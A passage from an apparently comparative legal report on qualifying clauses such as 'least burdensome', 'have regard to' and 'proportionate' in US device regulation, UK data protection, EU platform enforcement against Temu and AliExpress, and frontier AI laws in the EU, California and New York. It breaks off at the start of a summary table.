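Also in 2011, Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen published a study of the 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had classed as the most serious, involving a risk of grave harm or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) and approved 21 (19%), while 8 (7%) were exempt from review.

These shares are weak evidence against clearance, because far more devices take that route. In GAO's figures, clearances outnumber approvals by about 100 to 1 overall, but by less than 4 to 1 among the serious recalls. Approved devices therefore had a far higher rate of serious recalls, but this does not show that approval works badly, because it covers the most dangerous products. Ralph Hall, a law professor, calculated that more than 99.5% of clearances in those years had led to no serious recall.

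Comparing cleared devices with one another avoids part of this problem. Kadakia and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 that devices whose predicate had had the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to have one too. That fits the committee's worry about chains of predicates, though the link may partly reflect that some kinds of device are riskier than others.

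Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A recall can be a corrected label or a software update, with patients keeping the device. A company that monitors its products well will find more faults and so recall more devices, and a harmful device that nobody investigates is not counted.

Defenders of fast clearance add that delay harms patients who go without a better device. The economist Parker Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved into a lower risk class with similar types that it had not moved. Innovation and the number of new firms increased after the change, and prices fell. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably rise, and for some types they fell. Rogers suggests that manufacturers took more care because lighter review exposed them to more lawsuits, which fits the difference between *Lohr* and *Riegel*. However, the FDA chooses which devices to reclassify, presumably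 those it understands well.

Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) came to a different conclusion about heart stents. They compared Europe, where stents reached patients sooner after less testing, with the United States. They estimated that the American testing requirements were close to the best balance between early access and knowledge about the devices, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. The two findings are compatible because extra evidence is more useful for a new implant than for a familiar device.

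None of these studies isolates the effect of the least burdensome requirement. The clearance route is 21 years older than the requirement, which adds only an instruction about how much proof the agency should request under that route.

### The British duty to consider innovation

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added section 120B to the Data Protection Act 2018, with effect from 20 August 2025. As set out in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), the regulator must "have regard to" five matters when carrying out its data protection work, so far as they "appear to the Commissioner to be relevant":

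- the desirability of promoting innovation;
- the desirability of promoting competition;
- the importance of preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime;
- the need to safeguard public and national security;
- the fact that children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks.

According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), these duties rank below a principal objective, which is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promote public trust in its use. The regulator must also publish a strategy for carrying out its new duties, consult other regulators about growth, innovation and competition, and report to Parliament every year. The Act also gave it more power to investigate, including the power to compel people to attend interviews.

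### What "have regard to" requires

British courts treat "have regard to" as a duty about how an authority reaches a decision. The authority must genuinely consider the matter, with enough information to understand it, but may then decide that something else matters more.

The rule affects procedure, as the closure of the Independent Living Fund showed. The fund helped severely disabled people pay for care at home. Ministers must have "due regard" to equality, and in *Bracking* (2013) the Court of Appeal quashed the decision to close the fund because officials had not told the minister plainly how hard the closure would be for its users. The government reconsidered with better information and made the same decision. The High Court upheld it in 2014, and the fund closed the next year.

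Planning law contains almost the same phrase as section 120B. Ministers who write national policy statements must have regard to the desirability of mitigating climate change. Campaigners challenged the 2018 statement that supported a third runway at Heathrow, arguing that the minister had not properly considered the Paris climate agreement. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2020. It held that the minister could decide how much weight to give the agreement, and that judges could interfere only if the choice was irrational.

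Stronger wording can create a stronger duty. Planning authorities must have "special regard" to the desirability of preserving listed buildings, and the Court of Appeal held in a 2014 case about a wind farm near a historic house in Northamptonshire that this meant giving preservation considerable weight. Section 120B omits the word "special" and lets the regulator judge which of the five matters are relevant, so a company could probably succeed in a challenge only if the regulator had ignored innovation altogether or dismissed it irrationally. Even then, the regulator could reconsider and reach the same result.

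An appeal against a fine might offer a company more, because the First-tier Tribunal can replace the regulator's decision with its own, as it did for Experian. But the argument will probably seldom change much. Since 2017 the ICO has had a similarly worded duty to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth, and it did little to help British Airways.

### The first year of the innovation duty

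In *Objective 2*, a chapter of its annual report for the year to March 2026, the ICO attributes several activities to its new duties. One is its sandbox, in which it helps companies develop new products within the law. More than 25 organisations have used it in five years. The ICO also assesses the impact of planned regulatory action to make sure it is proportionate. By its own estimate, its support for businesses is worth up to £233 million over five years. Most of these activities predate section 120B, and the government describes the new duties as partly formalising existing practice.

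In January 2026 the Technology and Business Secretaries also wrote to the ICO requesting a plan for safe innovation with AI, and the ICO published its response on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In July the regulator consulted on a draft strategy for 2026 to 2028. *Summer data protection forecast*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the draft reserves enforcement for "criminals and negligent or irresponsible organisations", but expects no significant change in practice. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September with the same role and powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

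Enforcement was already scarce before the duty began. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, counted two fines under the UK GDPR in the year to March 2025, compared with more than 200 each in Germany and Spain. The regulator issued no enforcement notices, and reprimands fell from 31 to 9. Skelly (2026), in *Analysis of Enforcement Action by the ICO in 2025*, found that the number of actions fell sharply in calendar year 2025 while the total value of fines rose.

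The larger fines continued after August 2025. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) puts the total for the year at £33.8 million, including more than £14 million for Reddit. In February 2026 the ICO also opened formal investigations into X and xAI over sexualised images made with the AI system Grok. In October it announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle data after it scrutinised them. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's warning that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

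The regulator may also be changing, less visibly, which complaints it pursues. In June 2026 critics threatened legal action over its new way of sorting complaints, which they likened to a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The innovation duty is an unlikely cause, since Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* cites unprecedented numbers of complaints and a serious shortage of capacity.

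### Priorities, evidence and judgments

In both countries the clauses seem to work mainly inside the agency, and judges seldom rely on either one to decide a case. The American clause governs what reviewers ask for, and companies enforce it by appealing to the reviewers' managers. Ministers and businesses can cite the British clause when they ask the regulator to put more effort into guidance and less into imposing burdens.

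The evidence is better for the FDA, whose duty is 29 years old and has been independently audited. But the agency kept no complete record of appeals before 2013, and the figures leave out companies that gave in without appealing. The British duty is little more than a year old, so the absence of judgments on it proves little so far. Most accounts of its effects come from the regulator.

Reddit's fine might lead to the first ruling on section 120B. Of the year's £33.8 million in fines, £18.3 million is under appeal. Capita gave up its right to appeal its £14 million fine, so Reddit's must be most of the disputed sum. If Reddit argues that the regulator overlooked innovation, the tribunal will have to decide how much section 120B adds to the regulator's duty, since its principal objective is still to protect personal data.

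## Online platforms in the EU: the Temu and AliExpress decisions

The British data regulator has to consider innovation before it acts against a company. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms do the first balancing themselves. They assess the risks their services pose and decide how to address them, and the European Commission then checks their work. In 2026 the Commission fined two Chinese marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, for doing this badly.

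### Assessing and mitigating systemic risks

A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires such a platform to assess the systemic risks of its service "diligently" at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content, such as listings for illegal products, and harm to elections, children and users' mental health. The assessment must be specific to the service and proportionate to the risks, so a more severe or more likely risk calls for more thorough work. The platform must also consider how its own systems add to the risks, including the recommender system that chooses what each user sees.

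Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has found. It suggests measures such as redesigning the service or strengthening moderation, but the platform chooses which to use. According to a recital, measures should be proportionate to the company's economic capacity and should not restrict people's use of the service unnecessarily. Wikipedia, a very large platform run by a charity, could plausibly say that it cannot afford a measure, but Alibaba, which owns AliExpress, could hardly do so.

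According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, only the Commission enforces these two articles, and it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National regulators supervise the smaller platforms and have done much less. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) notes that Germany's regulator opened proceedings on 1.3% of complaints and fined nobody in its first full year.

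These articles are the closest existing model for frontier AI duties. The EU's AI Act uses similarly open wording to require developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks themselves, and the Commission again enforces the rules. The main difference is the evidence available to the Commission. Testers can buy a phone charger on Temu and check whether it is safe, but they cannot measure the risk of a rare catastrophe by taking samples.

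The Commission announced both fines in press releases, which list its findings but give little of its legal reasoning.

### Temu's generic assessment

Temu's duties under these articles began in autumn 2024. The European consumer organisation BEUC had complained about Temu that May, and the Commission opened formal proceedings on 31 October. On 28 May 2026, the Commission fined Temu €200 million. The decision covered only Temu's risk assessment under Article 34 and left its mitigation measures for later.

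According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the 2024 assessment had three main faults:

- Temu relied on general information about the e-commerce sector instead of evidence about its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often shoppers in the EU were likely to come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its own design could spread them, including its recommendations and a programme that pays influencers to promote products.

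The evidence for the second fault came partly from mystery shopping, in which an independent testing organisation bought products on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities had also found high rates of illegal products in these categories.

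The Commission's announcement gives no exact percentages. The results also cannot show what share of Temu's products is illegal, because the testers chose the categories, and chargers and toys are probably among the riskier ones. But they are good evidence that Temu had underestimated the problem, and Temu could have run the same kind of test before writing its risk assessment. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that similar tests by BEUC found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

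The three faults imply that, for a valid assessment, a platform must use evidence about its own service, including public reports and product tests, to estimate realistically how often its users encounter each risk. It must also identify which of its features make the risk worse. The Commission did not say how many illegal listings would be acceptable. One official said the case was not about "100 or 200 illegal products" but about whether Temu had mechanisms to detect and stop them, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. Similarly, the Court of Justice held in the case of the hacked Bulgarian tax agency that a breach alone does not prove inadequate security.

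Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems. The second objection has some merit, because the Commission opened the case within weeks of Temu's duties taking effect and took 19 months to decide it. But a platform has to produce an adequate assessment every year, and later improvements do not make up for an inadequate earlier one. Those improvements are more relevant to what the company still has to change.

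### AliExpress: staffing, metrics and penalties

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine under the Act so far. This decision covered both articles, so it is more informative about what counts as adequate mitigation.

The Commission found that AliExpress had not realistically compared the number of its human moderators with the number of listings they had to review, and had overestimated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products. In the Commission's tests, AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them.

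The assessment used only one quantitative indicator and did not properly measure whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or reappearing in similar forms, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). The reports on the decision do not identify the indicator, but an invented example shows how a single figure can mislead. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 illegal listings, its software flags 10,000 of them, and its staff remove 9,800 of those. If the company reports only the share of flagged listings removed, it scores 98%, although 90,200 illegal listings remain on sale.

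The findings on mitigation concerned measures that existed but did not work:

- Illegal products often stayed online for several weeks after AliExpress had detected them.
- The company had a penalty policy for traders who sold illegal products, but the shops it penalised could continue trading.
- Traders could avoid stricter checks by listing a product in the wrong category, and AliExpress had too few staff to notice.
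- Its "brand authorisation" system, meant to keep out counterfeits, was also understaffed, and traders easily got around it.

The Commission judged AliExpress partly against the company's own policies, as the British data regulator did with British Airways and Capita, and partly on the results of the Commission's tests. No harmonised standard sets how many moderators a platform needs per million listings, and the Commission did not propose a number. The Commission had to prove the infringement, but AliExpress's own assessments for 2023 and 2024 provided much of the evidence.

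Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said "Scale is not an excuse" in *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Poland's highest administrative court had rejected a similar argument about scale from Bisnode. The reasoning for rejecting it is stronger for a marketplace, because AliExpress earns money from its volume of sales and more listings expose more people to unsafe goods.

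The Commission also used innovation as an argument against AliExpress. Article 1 of the Act is an innovation clause because its purposes include an online environment "that facilitates innovation". CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, from a European documentation centre in Spain, summarises the finding that counterfeiters harm businesses that invest in design, safety testing and innovation. The innovation to be protected here was that of the brands, which benefit from stricter moderation.

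### Small fines for large companies

| | Temu | AliExpress |
|---|---|---|
| Articles breached | 34 | 34 and 35 |
| Users in the EU | 130 million | 193 million |
| Fine | €200 million | €550 million |
| Fine per EU user | €1.54 | €2.85 |
| Share of the parent group's annual revenue | About 0.4% | About 0.45% |

The user numbers come from *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026). The revenue shares come from The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* and Start Magazine's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a hefty fine*, which puts Alibaba's 2025 revenue at €122 billion. The €550 million AliExpress fine equals less than two days of that revenue. If the 6% limit applies to the revenue of the whole group, both fines were less than a tenth of the maximum.

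AliExpress also called its fine disproportionate, and said it ignored a "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements. The Commission said it had considered the nature of the infringements, the number of users affected and the duration, which for AliExpress ran until at least June 2025. The Commission published no calculation with either announcement, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the amounts fit the infringements. British Airways made the same complaint about its data protection fine. Relative to revenue, though, the companies' claim that the fines are disproportionate looks weak.

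The Commission treated the newness of the Act as a mitigating factor when it fined AliExpress. As in the German ruling on 1&1, open wording reduced the penalty but did not excuse the breach. The announcement of Temu's fine mentions no such discount, although the duties had applied to Temu for a much shorter time. The discount should shrink with each published decision, because later platforms will find it harder to claim they did not know what an assessment must contain. In *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, Jahangir (2026) also expects that future fines could be higher.

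### Action plans and a second case against Temu

A fined platform must send the Commission a plan for fixing the breach. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, has a month to give an opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide. If the platform does not comply, the Commission can impose recurring penalty payments.

The Commission accepted Temu's plan on 26 October 2026. Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its platform, with "reliable metrics" for whether its measures reduce the risk. It will also examine the limits of its moderation, the effect of its recommender system and how sellers use its features to promote illegal goods. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu must produce an interim assessment, covering the six months to 30 November, within four months.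 The plan sets no target for how many illegal products may remain, so the Commission will have to judge the new assessment much as it judged the old one.

AliExpress's plan was due on 20 October, according to that morning's *Explicador. AliExpress na mira de Bruxelas* (Laranjeira, 2026). If the company met the deadline, the Commission should decide by about 20 December.

The Board's opinion does not bind the Commission. When X, formerly Twitter, submitted a plan after its own €120 million fine, the Board thought some of the measures insufficient. The Commission asked for clarifications and then accepted the plan.

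Three weeks after accepting Temu's plan, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against the company, this time under Article 35. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* uses the full phrase "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) gives the details:

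- Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products, and often does not check the reports it receives.
- It classifies toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but does not give them priority for physical checks.
- It has not increased its inspections or its human moderators as listings have grown.
- Traders can commit many serious infringements before Temu suspends a store, and if it closes one they can continue selling through others.

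The second point is the most damaging because Temu had correctly identified the risk but not acted on it. These findings are preliminary, and Temu can read the file and reply before the Commission decides. Still, they cast doubt on Temu's suggestion in May that its problems lay mainly in an old assessment.

### Design changes at TikTok and Meta

In the marketplace cases, the Commission mostly asked companies to make their existing controls work. Its 2026 preliminary findings on social media go further, because the risk in those cases comes from features that the companies built to keep people using the service.

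On 6 February the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. It thought that users could easily dismiss TikTok's existing screen-time tools and that parents needed time and skill to use its parental controls. It suggested turning off infinite scroll over time and introducing effective screen breaks. TikTok called the findings an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

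The Commission reached a similar preliminary view on Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) quotes the Commission's demands that TikTok "needs to change the basic design of its service" and that Meta "needs to implement design changes". Chapman, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre in Washington, argues that such demands need measurable targets and independent monitoring to have a lasting effect.

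Other preliminary findings concern children. In March the Commission criticised four pornography sites for relying on visitors to declare their own age, and in April it found that Meta did not effectively keep children under 13 off its services. In July it objected to TikTok's safeguards for minors' accounts.

Proportionality is likely to matter more in these cases than in the marketplace ones. Unlike the sale of dangerous chargers, infinite scroll is legal, many adults like it, and removing it could cost a platform advertising revenue. TikTok could argue that a better reminder to take a break would be enough, so requiring a redesign fails the necessity step of the proportionality test. The Commission would then have to show that a better reminder would not be enough. Its criticism of the existing tools looks like preparation for that argument.

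Regulators can change a design with less argument when the rules are more specific. On 26 November 2026, Temu promised to remove games such as "spin the wheel" that shoppers had to play to enter the marketplace, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). National authorities obtained this promise under consumer protection law, two years after they first objected. The Commission's DSA investigation into Temu's possibly addictive design began at about the time of that first objection and was still open in May.

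### Cases closed by commitments

A company can avoid a finding of infringement if the Commission accepts its commitments and makes them binding. Breaking a commitment is then a breach of the Act, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* explains. AliExpress settled most of its case this way on 18 June 2025, including the parts on advertising transparency and on how users report illegal products. A monitoring trustee checks whether it complies. TikTok settled a case about its advertising archive on 5 December 2025, the same day the Commission fined X partly for defects in a similar archive.

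Early engagement can help companies avoid fines, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff concludes, but only for the parts of a case that their commitments cover. AliExpress's commitments did not cover its risk assessment or mitigation, and the Commission issued preliminary findings on both on the day it accepted the commitments. AliExpress later argued that the fine did not take its voluntary commitments into account, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

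Transparency duties are probably easier to settle than risk-assessment duties because both sides can describe the remedy precisely. For example, it is clear whether an archive contains the text of each advertisement. A promise to assess risk well is much harder to write, and Jahangir reports that the Commission thought AliExpress's commitments lacked specific, measurable targets.

### How the Commission used "proportionate"

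In its public account of these cases, the Commission uses "proportionate" to criticise measures that are too weak. It considers Temu's spot checks inadequate because the company knows that toys are risky and has many of them on sale, and TikTok's tools inadequate because they do little against a serious risk. The word appears alongside "effective", which matters more. Nearly all the findings on AliExpress's mitigation concern whether a measure achieved anything, and a measure that achieves nothing cannot be proportionate to a serious risk, however little it costs.

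In the first Temu decision, the Commission relied on the duty to assess risks "diligently". Proportionality played no visible part, and the Commission did not discuss how much a platform has to spend on its assessment.

None of these companies is known to have won a point by proving that a better measure would cost too much. In its findings on staffing, the Commission expected the number of moderators to keep up with the number of listings, which suggests it would be unlikely to accept such an argument. Britain's data regulator similarly expected more of Capita because of its size. However, the companies may have made detailed arguments about cost that the press releases leave out, and the full decisions could show that the Commission weighed them.

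The companies invoke the principle of proportionality mainly against their fines. The EU's General Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes under the Digital Services Act. X has challenged its fine there, and AliExpress has said it will appeal. Temu said in May that it was considering its options.

The General Court has already considered whether the duties as a whole are proportionate. Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform, arguing that the additional duties infringed its freedom to conduct a business. The court dismissed the challenge in November 2025. It accepted that the duties could be expensive and require complex technical solutions, but held that the legislature had not made a manifest error in deciding that very large marketplaces can pose systemic risks. The Court of Justice applied the same lenient test to the ban on hormones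 in livestock farming. The Amazon judgment settles that the legislature may impose such duties, but not how many moderators or inspections Article 35 requires. AliExpress's appeal could bring that question before the General Court.

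## Qualifying clauses in frontier AI law and their first enforcement

The European Commission could fine Temu because testers had bought unsafe chargers and toys on its site. Test purchases can't reveal the worst harms that the most capable AI models might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also enforced the AI Act's duties on the developers of these models. California has had a law on the same companies since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, the developer first decides how much safety work is enough. The laws differ mainly in the standard an enforcer can then use to judge that decision.

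### Four duties and their qualifiers

The AI Act's frontier duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's annotated copy of the rules, the law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission has to adjust this threshold where necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The phrase refers here to how capable models have become, while in the duties themselves it refers to how well developers test them.

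The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets out four duties. A developer must:

1. evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, "without undue delay";
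4. ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The second duty is the broadest, and it has no qualifier. A developer that has halved a risk cannot tell from the article whether it must reduce it further. The limit appears in Article 56, on codes of practice, which requires the measures in a code to be proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. This proportionality clause is narrow because it mentions neither the cost of a measure nor what the company can afford.

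The innovation clause is in Article 1, which lists "supporting innovation" among the purposes of the Act. None of the four duties refers to it. A company could ask a court to read "adequate" in light of that purpose, but the argument would probably not succeed on its own, because the same sentence also lists a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

Proportionality plays its clearest role in penalties. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting the fine, it must take "due account of the principles of proportionality and appropriateness" and of the commitments the company made under a code of practice. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Proportionality played a similar role under the GDPR, where fines were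 cut back much more often than findings of infringement.

The Act also partly settles who bears the burden of proof. A developer that follows a harmonised standard will be presumed to comply, and until such a standard exists, developers may rely on the Code of Practice. A developer that does neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### The forefront of research

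Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the Code's systemic-risk chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, as independent experts, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so signatories get less from it than they would from a harmonised standard.

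The AI Act does not define "state of the art", but the Code does. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the glossary of its final text, defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time. On the German ladder of technical benchmarks, best practice would sit near the bottom, since it depends on acceptance in the industry, and the forefront of research near the top. The medical device standard ISO 14971 uses "state of the art" to mean generally accepted good practice, which falls short of the Code's definition.

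The definition is hard to apply in such a small industry. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and some of the best safety methods may be known to only one of them. The Court of Justice faced a similar problem with the development-risk defence and counted only accessible knowledge. The Code has no such limit, so a developer cannot be sure whether a rival's unpublished technique counts as part of the forefront.

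The Code requires the state of the art mainly for measuring risk. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate a model, bring out its full abilities during testing, work out how harm could occur and estimate how likely it is. Their written safety framework must also be state of the art. For protections, the Code generally uses "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Suitability and necessity are the first two steps of the proportionality test. The definition omits the third, under which a measure's burdens must not outweigh its benefits.

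### When a developer may do less

Under the first recital, a measure will often have to match the state of the art to count as appropriate, but a developer may use a less advanced method if that is enough for systemic risk to be "conclusively ruled out". Suppose a developer wants to know whether a small model could help someone make a pathogen. If the model does no better than guessing on a cheap multiple-choice quiz about laboratory methods, the developer has a good argument that it can skip an expensive trial with volunteers in a real laboratory. If the model scores well, the quiz does not rule out the risk, and the developer needs the stronger test. The word "conclusively" puts the burden on the developer, and a merely reassuring result would not be enough.

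The Code also contains some specific exemptions:

- A model that is less capable than one whose parameters anybody can download is exempt from the commitment on security, since stealing it would gain a thief little.
- A developer can do without independent external evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of an outside check as added uncertainty when it judges the risk.
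- A company can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective.
- Small companies can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help.

The largest exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer does not have to use external evaluators or publish a summary of its report. This works much like the American clearance of medical devices by comparison with an older product, and has a similar weakness, because a reference model may have been on the market before the Code existed and so may never have gone through its full assessment. But the Code is stricter in some respects. The developer must know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score higher on relevant tests, beyond minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.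 If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the full work.

Even a developer that uses the best methods still has wide discretion, because it sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It must define and justify measurable levels of risk, add a safety margin, and stop if the model fails the developer's test. Its report to the AI Office must explain in detail why it went ahead.

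### What the recitals add

The recital on proportionality repeats that assessment and mitigation "should be proportionate to the risks". The degree of scrutiny, especially the level of detail in documents and reports, therefore varies with the risk, and a developer need not repeat an assessment that still fits the model. Unlike British workplace law, the recital does not compare cost with benefit.

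Under the recital on innovation, the Code should encourage developers to improve safety methods, including targeted safeguards that block dangerous uses while preserving useful ones, such as biomedical research. More efficient methods also count, but only if they achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". British safety inspectors apply nearly the same rule to companies that want to depart from recognised good practice.

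Two other recitals support a strict reading. One says that precaution has an important role where scientific data are lacking. The other says that signatories should interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A company that relies on "proportionate" to justify doing less would have to reconcile its reading with that aim.

Signatories to the Code must also record their key decisions and why they chose a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method. British Airways lost part of its case because it could not find its assessment, the kind of record that signatories have promised to keep.

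### Reading a commitment with two principles

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal report published on 28 October, is an early example of how lawyers may interpret the Code. It covers Commitment 8, which requires a company to assign four roles for systemic risk within the company (overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance) and to give the people in them appropriate resources.

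The report uses the ordinary methods of EU law, which consider a provision's wording, context and purpose. It also considers two general principles, proportionality and *effet utile*, the rule that a provision should have practical effect. These principles often conflict. For example, Measure 8.1 requires a company to allocate the roles to suit its structure and complexity. A company of 200 people could cite proportionality to argue that one board member is enough for oversight, and the Code accepts this for small firms. But *effet utile* would count against letting the head of product also monitor the product's risks, because the monitoring would then have little effect.

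The report sets priorities for companies and includes a checklist for Measure 8.1. It gives the AI Office a detailed document to cite, though it does not bind courts. A company that ignores the checklist may have to explain why.

### California: a duty to keep one's own promises

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure instead. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and the main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

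Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to a list of subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model internally. The closest requirement to a technical benchmark is that the company must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it may describe an approach that uses few of them.

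The attorney general can therefore enforce SB 53 mainly by comparing a company's conduct with its own framework. The British data regulator similarly held Capita to an internal target for answering alerts, but it could also rely on the independent duty in Article 32. California has no such duty behind the framework, so a company that sets itself demanding rules takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

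In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required the safeguards only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because OpenAI had written the framework, it could clarify the wording itself afterwards, whereas a court would resolve an ambiguity in a statute.

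SB 53 also bans making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement gives courts an outside standard for judging what a company says about its safety, though not for judging how safe its models are.

Under California's law, the company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Under the European Code of Practice, signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks, along with model reports redacted only where national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and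 only if one is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. The public therefore receives more information under California's law than under the Code, while officials receive less.

### New York: a qualifier removed with its duty

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

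The amended act follows California's model. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and may redact it on grounds similar to California's. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers.

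Both states thus considered a duty with a familiar qualifier and dropped it. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" would have let a judge or jury compare a developer's precautions with those of a careful company, much as the jury did with the Ryobi table saw. Companies fairly objected that nobody could predict the result in so new a field. But the same vagueness would have allowed the law to reach a company whose written policy was poor.

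### Washington and the "minimally burdensome" standard

Some federal politicians want to override these state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and tied some federal broadband money to the states' conduct. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that place undue burdens on AI.

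An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress preempts it or a court strikes it down. If a federal statute adopted the "minimally burdensome" standard and required a regulator to prove that no lighter rule would work, the regulator could face the same problem that the Environmental Protection Agency had with asbestos.

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before releasing them, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Bills that this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced to be considered again.

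### The clauses side by side

| Law | Duty | Qualifier | Who judges | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
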